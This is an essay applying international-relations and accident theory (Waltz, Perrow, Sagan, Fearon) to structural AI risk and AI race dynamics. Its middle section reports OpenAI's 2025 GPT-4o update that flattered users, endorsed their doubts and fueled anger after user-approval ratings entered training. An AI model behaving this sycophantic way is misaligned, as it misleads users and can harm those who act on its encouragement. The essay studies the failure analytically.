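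The case that best supports Perrow is the crash of a bomber that served as a backup to an early warning radar. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if the radar suddenly went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether the base had been attacked or the connection had broken. In January 1968, the bomber on this mission crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one of the bombs had detonated, the radar and the bomber would have gone silent together, as headquarters expected them to in a Soviet attack.

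The forces also did not always learn from their mistakes. In November 1979, a training exercise again got into a live warning system, and screens in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, and he added that learning was poor partly for political reasons, because units and commanders protect their reputations by playing down mistakes or blaming a junior operator. The United States got through the Cold War without an accidental nuclear explosion, which is some evidence of good organization, but the near misses make it hard to credit good organization alone.

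### Waltz answers Sagan

In 1981 Waltz argued that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might make war less likely. Sagan thought the opposite, and the two debated the question in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book they wrote together and first published in 1995. Waltz maintained there that "more may be better", and Sagan that "more will be worse".

*Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (Knopf, 2002) sets out the two arguments. Both sides agree on what could go wrong. A rival might attack while a country was still building its first weapons, a country might deploy its weapons where a first strike could destroy them all, or someone might set one off by accident or without authority. Waltz thought the damage from a nuclear war would be so large and so obvious that the leaders of any state would take care to prevent all of this. He also thought prevention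 was easy, because nuclear weapons are small enough to move and hide, a few survivors are enough to retaliate with, and an attacker will not dare to strike unless completely certain of finding every weapon.

Sagan objected that military organizations and bureaucracies, not "states", control nuclear weapons. He expected officers to be more willing than civilians to attack a rival before it could arm, and to neglect dull work such as hiding the weapons and protecting them against accidents. Even if a president is terrified of nuclear war, safety also depends on people with more ordinary concerns, such as those responsible for the wiring at Volk Field.

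Waltz thus gave organizations little independent weight. He predicted what the people who handle the weapons will do from the situation their states are in, and he thought that situation dangerous enough to make almost any government careful, whatever its form. This applies the third image to the inside of the state. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a hostile review in The National Interest, accuses the book of "rationalist fallacies", and Waltz does assume that organizations will act sensibly when everyone can see the danger.

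Knopf makes the more useful criticism that a theory can be right nearly every time, and so be the one social scientists would usually prefer, yet still be a bad guide to policy if the exceptions are nuclear wars. This criticism applies especially to Waltz because his theory does not claim to explain particular wars, and an accidental nuclear war would be one. Sagan has the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether organizations make nuclear weapons unsafe, but Waltz may still be right that nuclear weapons make deliberate war between great powers much less likely. Knopf thinks both effects are real and that policymakers have to weigh them against each other.

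Waltz's case is weaker still for AI, because it requires a danger that nobody can miss, and people disagree about how dangerous AI is. A developer that thinks of its next release as a routine product update does not feel the fear that Waltz relied on. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It reports that critics of the comparison point to several differences, including the disagreement over AI's dangers, the large role of private companies in developing AI, and the technology's many ordinary uses.

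### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI released an update of that sort in April 2025. It had already made five major updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and expected this one to be fairly subtle. Instead, the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update. OpenAI later gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

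The fault arose in a late stage of training, in which the model writes answers, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

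OpenAI then tested the finished model. Automated tests of its abilities and behavior generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, even though OpenAI had been discussing it for some time and had researchers working on related problems.

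Some expert testers who talked with the model before release said it "felt" slightly off, but the results of the automated tests and the user trial supported releasing the update. OpenAI released it and now says this was the wrong decision.

The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

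Perrow's first property, interactive complexity, fits this case well because several changes that seemed harmless individually combined to produce an effect nobody had planned. The user trial also had a weakness like that of the bomber at Thule. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence that had helped cause the fault, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass. Only the testers picked up the problem, and OpenAI overruled them because the testers had no figures to set against those from the other tests.

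Tight coupling fits the case less well. OpenAI had days to notice the fault and could undo it, which a reactor crew cannot do once the core has started to melt. The case belongs with the research firms in Perrow's classification, where surprises are common and there is usually time to recover. Recovery does not undo every harm, though, since someone who acted on bad encouragement over that weekend could not take it back.

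OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them exactly and the user trial looked good. It also promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to the testers' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates. The Berkeley researchers thought reliable organizations learn in this way. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found the first statement thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage. Such openness is better than the concealment Sagan found in the Air Force, but OpenAI wrote the account itself, and promises made a week after a failure are not evidence that practice changed.

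### How well the match holds

Liberals and Marxists used the second image to explain what states want. A despot wants glory or taxes, and a capitalist class wants markets. An organizational accident, by contrast, goes against what the organization wants. OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior already discouraged flattery, so its staff considered the update a failure as soon as they understood it.

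Waltz mentions one second-image explanation that comes closer to an accident. Some critics of constitutional government argued that its limits on rulers, however good for citizens, can prevent rulers from carrying out an effective policy of peace. Waltz notes that this defect makes a state less able to keep the peace, whereas the other defects on his list make it more inclined to fight. A developer with poor testing also has a defect of ability. But Waltz gives the idea only a few lines, and his argument with the liberals and the Marxists is about states' inclination to fight.

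The closest AI counterpart to their theories would be an argument about developers' motives. Hobson believed that a small group of financiers had pushed Britain into the Boer War against the national interest. Someone could similarly argue that a company which earns more when people spend more time with its chatbot will want the chatbot to please them, even if this harms them somewhat. The harm would come from the company's goals, and better testing would not prevent it because the company would be deliberately measuring the wrong thing. OpenAI describes the GPT-4o release as a misjudgment and reports no such motive, though a company would be unlikely to disclose one.

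As in the second image, the cause of an organizational accident lies inside an institution, and the remedy is to reform that institution. Waltz's main objection to this remedy is that a state that reforms alone still has to fear its neighbors. This objection is weaker for accidents, because a developer that tests more carefully will have fewer accidents of its own whatever other developers do, even if the testing slows it down relative to them. The objection applies in full only to an accident large enough to harm people everywhere, because even the most careful developer would then depend on the care of all the others.

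## The third image: how anarchy permits war

A careful developer that depends on all the others being careful is in much the same position as the hunters in a story Waltz took from the eighteenth-century philosopher Rousseau. Five hungry men, living before governments exist, meet by chance and agree to trap a stag. A fifth of the stag would satisfy each man. Then a hare comes within reach of one of them. The hare would satisfy him too, so he leaves his post to grab it, and the stag escapes.

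### The stag hunt

Spinoza would have said that passion had overcome the hunter's reason, which Waltz thinks is only half right. The hunter can reason that he will eat better in the long run if the group learns from experience that cooperation works. But he can also reason that if he ignores the hare, the man next to him may chase it and leave him with nothing to eat. To rely on the hunt, he would have to know that all five see their interests in the same way, will agree at once on what to do when something unexpected happens, and will stay at their posts. Because the difficulty lies partly in the hunters' situation, Rousseau refused to call the deserter either rational or irrational.

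Neither Rousseau nor Waltz turned the story into a calculation, but some invented numbers show how much trust the hunt requires. Let a hare be worth 1 to a hunter and a share of the stag be worth s. Suppose that any hunter can catch a hare if he wants one, that trapping the stag takes all five men, and that each of the other four stays at his post with probability p, whatever the rest do. The chance that all four stay is p⁴, so a hunter who stays can expect s × p⁴. Staying pays better than deserting if

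s × p⁴ > 1.

If a share of the stag is worth three hares, a hunter should stay only if p, the probability that each companion stays, exceeds about 0.76. If he thinks each of his four companions is 90 percent reliable, staying is worth 3 × 0.9⁴, or about 1.97 hares, so he should stay. If he thinks each is 70 percent reliable, staying is worth only about 0.72 hares, so he should take the hare, even though he would rather have the stag and thinks each companion will probably stay.

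In Waltz's telling, a share of the stag and a hare each satisfy one man's hunger, so s is 1 and any doubt makes the hare the better choice. This assumption makes the story gloomier than it needs to be, because a successful hunt gives the hunter nothing more than the hare would. Waltz's remark about the long run suggests a higher s, since learning to cooperate is worth more than one meal.

Now suppose somebody can punish a deserter by reducing his payoff by 0.5. The hare is then worth only 0.5 to him. At s = 3, he should stay if p exceeds about 0.64, even though he is as hungry and selfish as before.

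| Value of a share of the stag | Reliability needed without a penalty | Reliability needed with a penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staying never pays | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The penalty probably also helps by giving each hunter reason to think the others more reliable, since he knows they fear it too. Cooperation is harder in larger groups. With s at 3 and no penalty, a hunter with one companion needs him to be only 33 percent reliable, but a hunter with nineteen companions needs each of them to be 94 percent reliable.

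The hunt can also succeed without any penalty. When s is 3, hunters have good reason to stay if they all expect one another to stay, and to desert if they all expect desertion. Without an authority, either outcome is possible, and which one occurs depends on the hunters' beliefs about each other. Waltz pays less attention to this than his critics do.

### From hunters to states

To apply the story to war, Waltz must treat states as hunters, and he admits that saying an abstraction acts defies common sense. He argues in defense that a state must sometimes speak with a single voice in foreign policy. Citizens who disagree usually go along, either because they cannot force a change or because they feel loyal to their country. For example, an infantryman who wishes he were elsewhere still shoots at the enemy.

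Rousseau did not think good government would solve the problem, whereas Kant hoped that well-governed states would come to obey a common law voluntarily. Rousseau thought that even a well-governed republic might enter an unjust war, because a policy can be good for all its citizens and bad for everyone else. He also thought that fear could lead a state to attack even if it only wanted to keep what it had, since a state that cannot be sure of peace will want to start the war at the time that suits it best. He therefore described many offensive wars as "unjust precautions".

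Waltz uses trade to show how two harmless aims can collide. Suppose two countries each want to make their citizens richer. The first taxes imports to get better terms from the second, which replies with a tariff of its own. Each new tariff makes the two countries poorer overall, but the one that imposes it wins back a little of what it has just lost, so they keep adding tariffs. Two countries alone might foresee the result and stop. When there are many, each can hope to escape retaliation, so it tries to gain from its own tariffs without losing the benefits of cooperation.

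Inside a country, the government can usually end such a contest. When the first oil pipelines threatened the livelihoods of teamsters who hauled oil out of the Pennsylvania fields, the teamsters fought what Waltz calls a series of small-scale wars to stop the pipelines. A government can punish people who do this, or pay them to adjust. Waltz thinks that making a decision is often more important than making the correct one, because people will otherwise settle the matter by force. Between states, there is usually no authority to make that decision. Francis I of France was supposedly asked what differences explained his constant wars with the emperor Charles V, and answered that there were none, because they both wanted control of Italy.

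### Bank robbers and permissive causes

Anarchy permits war without starting any particular one, a distinction Waltz explains with an example about banks. He would like a million dollars, but this wish does not cause him to rob a bank. If banks were easier to rob, wishes like his would lead to many more robberies. One man's greed and boldness help explain why he robbed a bank, but if robberies increased after a city cut its police force, the cut is the more likely explanation.

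Anarchy is a permissive cause of war, just as weak policing is a permissive cause of robbery. Wars occur, Waltz writes, "because there is nothing to prevent them". A state's desire for a neighbor's land, like a robber's greed, is an efficient cause.

Waltz takes his efficient causes from the first two images. Every war begins with the acts of particular people or states, and explaining those acts requires knowing who was in charge, what kind of government they ran and what they wanted. The third image explains why such acts can lead to war. Waltz concludes that the first two images are needed to know what forces shape policy, and the third to judge how important those forces are or predict their results. He finds a model for this in the *Federalist Papers*, the 1787 and 1788 essays supporting the American constitution. John Jay argued that if the thirteen states split into several confederations,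 these would live in constant fear of one another. Alexander Hamilton supplied the efficient causes by adding that men are "ambitious, vindictive, and rapacious".

The division is not clear-cut. Waltz includes size, location and power among the special circumstances that lead one state to attack another. But a state is strong or weak only in comparison with its neighbors, so its power depends on the system as well as on the state. In his 1988 article, Waltz treats the number of great powers as part of the system's structure, which moves at least some facts about power from the second image to the third.

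### Wars fought from fear of the future

Efficient and permissive causes are easiest to separate when one state wants what another has, and harder to separate in a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Waltz imagines a state A that fears it will be unable to cut state B "down a peg" ten years from now. B may have done nothing wrong and may not be planning anything. A attacks anyway, because nobody can guarantee that B will leave it alone once B is stronger. A's fear is the efficient cause of the war, but Waltz points out that this fear is itself produced by anarchy, the permissive cause.

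This is why Waltz thinks that settling disputes one at a time will not end war. A. A. Milne attributed the ten million deaths of the First World War to Austria-Hungary's wish to avenge one archduke. Waltz replies that the immediate causes of wars are often trivial but are seldom enough to explain them. If state A fears state B's growth, a fair compromise over a border village leaves A just as afraid.

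Political scientists often speak of the "shadow of the future", meaning that people who expect to deal with each other again have a reason to behave well now. In his 2001 preface, Waltz points out that the future can also be a reason to fight, and his main example is the First World War. German generals in 1914 expected Russia to have a much larger army and better railways within a few years, and some of them preferred to fight before that happened. Writers who worry about a race for advanced AI often have a similar fear.

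Fear of this kind does not always lead to war. After 1945, as Waltz notes, some Americans wanted to bomb the Soviet Union before it could build an atomic weapon. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons until 1949, had good reason to expect to lose it, and was in the same anarchy as every other state, but it did not attack. Waltz's account explains why leaders have such fears better than it explains when they act on them.

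### A constant condition and a rare event

War between states is rare. Lopez and Johnson (2017), in *The Determinants of War in International Relations*, give a rate of about one in 14,000 pairs of states per year. Researchers commonly define war as sustained combat between organized armed forces that kills at least 1,000 people in battle within twelve months. A world of 190 states has about 18,000 pairs, so at that rate one or two pairs would be at war in a typical year. The rate varies widely among pairs. Bolivia and Nepal have neither a reason nor the means to fight each other, while great powers have fought more often than other states.

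All these pairs exist under anarchy, and nearly all of them are at peace. Waltz objected to explaining war by human nature because a constant cannot explain a change. In *Anarchy and War*, Pechlivanis (2012) accuses him of a double standard for not applying the same objection to anarchy. Waltz had already answered in 1959, and repeated in 1988, that anarchy explains why war recurs but not why any given war breaks out. In his 2001 preface, he adds that the book was not out of date because the great events of recent decades had left anarchy in place.

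A constant condition can, in principle, explain why war recurs. Suppose that two rivals have a 1 percent chance of going to war in any given year. The chance of at least one war within a century is then 63 percent. A condition that kept the yearly chance at 1 percent would explain why war kept returning, though not why it came in a particular year. To attribute the recurrence to anarchy, however, one would need to know that the yearly chance would be lower if the rivals had a common authority over them.

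### Suganami's missing device

In *On the Causes of War* (1996), the international relations scholar Hidemi Suganami separates three questions that people often confuse: what makes war possible at all, in what circumstances wars have been more frequent, and how a particular war came about. Waltz's claim that nothing prevents war answers the first question.

In *Understanding Man, the State, and War* (2009), Suganami argues that the third image is a bad explanation of what makes war possible and that Waltz makes several errors of logic in reaching it. Pechlivanis explains the main error. If the absence of something makes war possible, then its presence would have to make war impossible. Suganami calls the missing thing an "anti-war device" and argues that no such device could exist. Even a world government would not qualify, because countries with governments have civil wars. He also asks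 why Waltz looks for the missing device only in the international system. Human beings have nothing built into them that rules out war either, so human nature should also count as a permissive cause.

Suganami is right about the words "nothing to prevent them", and Waltz himself concedes that a weak world government would have to deal with civil wars. But the example of the banks supports a more modest claim, that groups fight more often when they have no common authority. Police make robbery less common, not impossible, and Waltz predicted only that crime would rise if the police grew weaker. The modest claim answers Suganami's question about frequency and also gives Waltz a reply about human nature. He can compare groups with and without a common authority, as he did when he contrasted peace within France with the wars between France and Germany, but nobody can compare ordinary human beings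 with a population that has an anti-war device built in.

The comparison does not clearly favor Waltz. Since 1945 the world has had many more civil wars than wars between states. The American union, which Jay and Hamilton recommended as a protection against war, later fought a civil war that killed more Americans than any foreign war has. Waltz could reply that civil wars tend to start where a government has lost control, leaving something like anarchy inside the state. There is some truth in this, but if he counts every peaceful country as governed and every violent one as anarchic, no evidence could count against his theory. He found the same fault with socialists who kept redefining "socialist".

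*Internal combustion*, a Times Higher Education review of Suganami's 1996 book, objects that Waltz's stress on anarchy is too closely tied to the Cold War to explain the disorder after 1989. Much of that disorder consisted of civil wars, which a theory of relations between states was never meant to explain. The reviewer still identifies a real limit, since these were the wars people most wanted to understand at the time.

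Pechlivanis compares blaming anarchy for war to saying that a sick man died because he took no medicine, when his illness killed him. The comparison is good, but it also helps Waltz. If patients with the same infection usually live in a hospital that has antibiotics and usually die in one that has none, a doctor would say that the second group died for lack of antibiotics. The infection put those patients in danger, and the lack of antibiotics explains why they did worse than the first group. Whether anarchy is like the missing medicine depends, again, on how often groups with a common authority fight.

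### How many great powers

By 1988 Waltz had a version of the third image that could explain some changes over time. Even under constant anarchy, the number of great powers can change. He argues that a bipolar world, which has two great powers, is safer than a multipolar world, which has several.

Waltz's main evidence is a contrast between 1914 and 1956. In 1914 each great power needed its allies too much to restrain them. If Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow or be left alone in the middle of Europe. If France marched, Russia had to follow for a similar reason. In 1956 Britain and France joined in an attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal and presented the United States with a fait accompli. The United States could refuse its support and put heavy financial pressure on Britain because its own safety did not depend on either ally.

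Waltz adds that when there are several great powers, they can easily misjudge who will oppose whom. Before each world war, German leaders could hope that their opponents would fail to unite. When there are only two great powers, they watch each other constantly and are more likely to overreact. Waltz considers overreaction the lesser evil because at worst it wastes money on arms and perhaps leads to limited wars.

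This partly answers the objection that a constant cannot explain a change. But the modern world has had only one long bipolar period, and it began at almost the same time as the nuclear age. Waltz knew this and did not think bipolarity alone could account for the long peace between the superpowers.

### Perception and habit

Even if the number of great powers matters, leaders still have to notice it and decide what it means. J. David Singer, an American political scientist, made a similar point in *International Conflict* (1960), a review of Waltz's book. He praised the three images but doubted that the international system was the most important of them, and suggested that the key variable might be how decision makers perceive, evaluate and respond to the system. In the stag hunt, this would mean that p matters more than the rules. Two hunters with the same trap and the same hares can have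 such different opinions of their companions that one stays and the other deserts.

Singer also questioned how Waltz had sorted his authors. Waltz had put Morgenthau with the writers who blame human nature, but Singer would have called him a third-image analyst, because his whole theory concerns how states behave within a system of states. If two careful readers can assign the same author to different images, the images are probably less distinct in practice than in theory.

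Waltz's standard reply works fairly well here. Leaders differ in how they see the world, but over many centuries some are bound to see a threat and act on it. War recurs as long as nobody can be certain of everybody else. The reply works less well when Waltz makes a more definite claim. In the 1988 article, he wrote that the Cold War was "firmly rooted in the structure of postwar international politics" and would last as long as that structure did. Over the next two years, Mikhail Gorbachev allowed the communist governments of eastern Europe to fall, and most of the hostility between the superpowers was gone before the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Waltz had defined structural change by the number of great powers, and there were still two when the Cold War ended. His defenders can answer that the Soviet Union gave up because it was falling behind economically, so a shift in power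 came first. That may be true, but such a shift was not a structural change by Waltz's definition.

Few researchers now argue about which image matters most. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, writes that they have turned to theories that combine several levels. This is close to what Waltz recommended at the end of his book, though without his view that the third image provides the framework for the other two.

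Alexander Wendt went further than Singer in his 1992 article *Anarchy Is What States Make of It*. Waltz had argued that states under anarchy must rely on self-help. Wendt replied that anarchy alone does not make self-help necessary. He considered it an institution, a habit that states formed through how they treated one another. Soviet missiles worried the United States more than British missiles did, although no authority stood above any of the three countries. Wendt thought that states that had learned to expect attacks from each other could also learn to expect help.

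Waltz cannot answer this by pointing out that war recurs, because Wendt can explain that too. States that expect attacks arm themselves, their neighbors take the arms as a sign of hostility, and each generation teaches the next to be afraid. Both theories fit a long history of war, but Wendt and Waltz disagree about states that have come to trust one another. Wendt would expect the trust to last if the states keep earning it, while Waltz would expect it to remain at risk as long as nobody can enforce it. The countries of western Europe have not fought each other since 1945, which fits Wendt's theory, but for most of that time they had American protection and a common enemy.

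Pechlivanis also cites the political scientist Randall Schweller's complaint that a theory in which every state wants only to survive describes a world of "all cops and no robbers". If no state wants to take anything, it is hard to see who would start a war. Waltz changed his mind about this. In 1959 he wrote that peaceful countries have to arm only if some other countries are ready to use force to get their way. In 1988 he wrote that a state of war would exist even if all states sought only their own safety. The two statements are easier to reconcile than they look, because a "state of war" in this tradition means that war is always possible, not that anyone is fighting. That requires only that each state thinks another might be a robber, even if none is, just as a hunter may desert because he suspects his companions, even when all of them would have stayed.

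### Why states do not settle for less

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), now one of the best-known articles on the causes of war, James Fearon argues that the lack of anyone to stop states from fighting does not explain why they fight. War does great harm to both sides, and nothing stops them from making a deal either, which would harm them less.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each. State A would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war over it, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. (These numbers are invented to illustrate Fearon's reasoning.) A can expect 60 minus 10, or 50, from a war, and B can expect 40 minus 10, or 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70, and B the rest, is therefore better for both than fighting. This range is 20 wide, which equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so such a range exists as long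 as war involves some loss.

Fearon distinguishes three ways to explain why states fight anyway. The first is that leaders are sometimes irrational, which is close to the first image. The second is that the leaders who order a war enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. The liberals of Waltz's second image said the same about despots. The third, which Fearon set out to develop, is that even rational leaders who consider all the losses may fail to agree on a peaceful settlement.

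He found two main reasons why they might fail. One is that each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and has a reason to exaggerate them. If A accurately claims a 60 percent chance of winning but B thinks A is bluffing, B may offer too little. Anarchy makes this worse because nobody can inspect both armies and announce the truth, but the same problem occurs in countries with working governments. Unions and employers there also bluff and misjudge each other, which leads to strikes that cost both sides money.

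The other reason is that states cannot bind themselves to keep a promise, and here anarchy does matter. Suppose B is growing stronger, so A's chance of winning a war will fall from 60 to 30 percent, and both sides care only about the final division of territory. B could promise to leave A with 55 permanently. Both would gain, since A could expect 50 from fighting now and B only 30. But once B is stronger, it can expect 70 minus 10, or 60, from a war, and only 45 from keeping its promise. B will then demand more, and A can hope to keep at most 40. Because A foresees this and can expect 50 from fighting now, it attacks.

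In Waltz's account of preventive war, A attacks because it fears what B may be able to do. Fearon adds the reason B cannot calm that fear by offering a generous settlement. A court that could enforce B's promises would prevent the war without changing what either state wants, much as the penalty in the stag hunt keeps the hunters at their posts.

The same calculation shows why most rising states do not provoke a war. If A's chance of winning were to fall only from 60 to 50 percent, B could later expect 40 from a war and 45 from keeping its promise, so it would keep the promise even without a court to enforce it. A promise becomes worthless only when the shift in power is large compared with the losses from fighting.

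Waltz's reply that he explains only recurrence does not really answer Fearon, who also wants to know why war recurs. Both men agree that disputes will keep arising. Fearon asks why some of them end in fighting when a bargain was available, and the absence of an authority fully explains only the cases in which an enforceable promise would have kept the peace. Fearon did not think he was refuting Waltz, whose later theory is usually called "neorealism". He wrote that his own explanations could just as well be called "neorealist", and that the theory lacked a clearly stated explanation of war.

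### Nuclear weapons and a weaker effect

In Fearon's argument, war can also become so costly that anarchy hardly matters. If each side expected a war to cost it more than 100, the whole value of the territory, both would prefer any division to fighting. A would expect to lose more than it gained by attacking, even if B were about to become much stronger.

Waltz reached a similar conclusion in 1988, using the argument about retaliation that he later used against Sagan. He wrote that the probability of major war among states with nuclear weapons "approaches zero".

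In 1959 Waltz had been much more skeptical. He made fun of people who expected new weapons to end war, among them Alfred Nobel with dynamite and Benjamin Franklin with the balloon. He imagined a prophet announcing the end of tribal warfare when somebody invented the spear. He also suggested that fear of the biggest weapons might lead to more small wars.

Waltz later classed the great change since 1945 as a change in the states, not in the system. States had acquired nuclear weapons, which he said had "dramatically reduced a structural effect", although anarchy remained unchanged. A permissive cause can stay in place while most of its effect disappears. His earlier guess about small wars has also held up. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, they fought over the mountains around Kargil in Kashmir. More than a thousand soldiers were killed, but neither side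 extended the war beyond that area.

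## Structural AI risk: how far it is a third-image idea

Waltz did not count nuclear weapons as a change in the structure of the international system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "structure" more broadly in their 2019 article on AI risk, to cover the whole situation in which people make decisions, including what they stand to gain or lose. In this sense, a new weapon or a railroad can change the structure.

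### Railroads and avalanches

In 1914, European armies traveled to the front by train, on timetables that interlocked so closely that a government had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though most governments thought they were defending themselves, because a government that waited to learn more might be attacked before its army was ready. Historians still disagree about how much the railroads mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. But the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, so anyone looking only for accidents and misuse would have overlooked their effect.

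Zwetsloot and Dafoe think most discussion of AI risk focuses on the last step before the harm, either a person misusing a system or a system malfunctioning, and neglects the conditions that led to it. This focus favors remedies aimed at that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for offenders. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare a disaster to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

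In Waltz's terms, a skier who sets off an avalanche is its efficient cause. The steep slope is only roughly a permissive cause, because it also makes a slide more likely, whereas a missing fence only permits one.

In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, AI and structure affect each other. AI can change the structure, for example by making missile submarines easier to find. Many analysts also worry that AI will help hackers more than defenders, which would give states more reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis begins. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also include economic effects. If AI favors large companies, it may produce monopolies, and if it makes personal data cheaper to collect and sell, people may lose privacy without anyone breaking a rule.

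The structure can also affect AI, because competition can lead people to build or use it less safely. As a civilian example, they give the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. As a military one, they cite Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would adopt weapons that choose their own targets only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

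### Whether changing one agent would help

If the police arrest a fraudster before he fakes a voice to steal money, the theft does not happen. Zwetsloot and Dafoe claim that many other risks would barely change if one agent behaved differently. One can use this claim to test whether a risk is structural by imagining a single person, company or state behaving better and considering how much the risk would fall.

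The answer can depend on how one describes the harm. If Austria-Hungary had not attacked Serbia, there would probably have been no world war in August 1914, so the risk of that particular war depended heavily on one state. But the German generals would still have feared Russia's growth, the mobilization timetables would still have interlocked, and another crisis might have started a similar war a few years later. The one-agent test, like Waltz's third image, therefore works best for harms that can come about in many ways over a long period.

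However, the test does not depend on anarchy. A traffic jam persists if one driver stays at home, even in a city with a government, police and traffic lights. For Waltz, the decisive fact about structure is that no authority stands above the states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat this only as something that makes the problem harder. They write that within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change people's incentives, and the main obstacle is that regulators lack money and competence. Between countries, they add, there is also no "overarching legitimate authority" that could put even an ideal rule into effect.

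In 2025, Shah, Dafoe and colleagues turned the test into a definition. They define structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems, and that would not have been prevented by "simply" changing one person's behavior or one system's alignment or safety controls. This standard is looser than the 2019 one. If one person's restraint would halve a risk, the risk would fail Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 test, which requires it to stay "basically" unchanged. But the harm could still happen, so it might count as structural under the later definition.

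Because the definition refers to one person and not one organization, it also includes some cases that belong to Waltz's second image. If a whole layer of managers neglects safety, replacing any one of them may not prevent an accident, even though the cause lies inside a single company. Shah and colleagues list "incentives, culture, etc." as the main driver of structural risk, and a company's culture is part of its internal make-up. They say their four areas of risk overlap, so this is not a mistake, but it means a risk can meet their definition without any rivalry between companies or states.

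Kilian goes further still. Borrowing from the study of complex systems, in which many parts interact and small changes can have large effects, he defines structural risks as dynamics that arise when people develop and use advanced AI within society. These include incentives, unequal power and chains of events in which each step feeds the next. He divides the risks into three groups by where the chain begins. In the first, it begins with social conditions, as when the custom of sharing software freely puts a powerful model in the hands of a hostile state. In the second, it begins with an AI system, as when social media algorithms push people toward more extreme views. The third group consists of feedback loops that make themselves worse. Kilian admits that sorting cases this way is something of a chicken-and-egg problem.

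*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) also uses complex systems to explain structural risk, and argues that interactions within a system can turn a limited misuse of AI into harm to a whole society. Such work can identify dangers that Waltz's theory would miss, but it also makes the category of structural risk very wide. Kilian illustrates indirect effects by tracing a line from the first coal-fired power plants and railroads to the movement of military equipment in the Second World War. If such a distant connection counts, nearly every risk has a structural cause, and he cites researchers who think that most AI risks do. Waltz's third image is narrower and easier to challenge, because one can check whether groups under a common authority fight less.

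### What AI could do to a fixed condition

No technology can end anarchy in Waltz's theory, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe are mostly interested in how technology changes the situation states face.

The nuclear example can still count as dangerous under both theories. Waltz thought nuclear weapons had made anarchy much less dangerous, because an attacker could not be certain of finding them all. If AI made the weapons easy to find, anarchy would become more dangerous again, though no greater than before.

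To see how good the search would have to be, suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and a rival has the same chance of finding each one, independently of the others.

| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all ten |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 90 percent | 35 percent |
| 99 percent | 90 percent |

Even at 99 percent, the attacker has a one in ten chance of missing at least one submarine, which could destroy several cities. On these figures Waltz's confidence looks reasonable. But the calculation understates the attacker's chance of finding all ten, because a new detection method that worked on one submarine would probably work on the others too. The chance of finding all ten would then be much closer to the chance of finding one. Even before anyone had such a method, a frightened government might escalate early in a crisis because it wrongly suspected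 that its submarines were no longer hidden.

### A race between two teams

Competition to build AI can also be dangerous in itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple mathematical model of such a race, in which several teams want to be the first to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between zero and some maximum. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

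A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on a number that Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At 0, the team does not care who builds the system, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability determines how much a team can gain by cutting corners. When the maximum is high, capabilities can vary widely, so the most capable team will usually win anyway and skipping precautions makes little difference.

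The model assumes that each team chooses the level of safety that is best for it, given what the others do. The resulting risk depends on what the teams know. The figures below follow from the model's formulas for two teams.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with enmity 1 and maximum capability 2 | Risk of disaster with enmity 0.5 and maximum capability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0 | 0 |
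| Only its own capability | 33 percent | 56 percent |
| Both capabilities | 42 percent | 42 percent |

In the middle column, two teams that know nothing are perfectly safe. If one team cut its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to about 55 percent, but its system would fail one time in ten. Its chance of winning with a system that works would fall slightly below 50 percent, so it would have no reason to cut corners.

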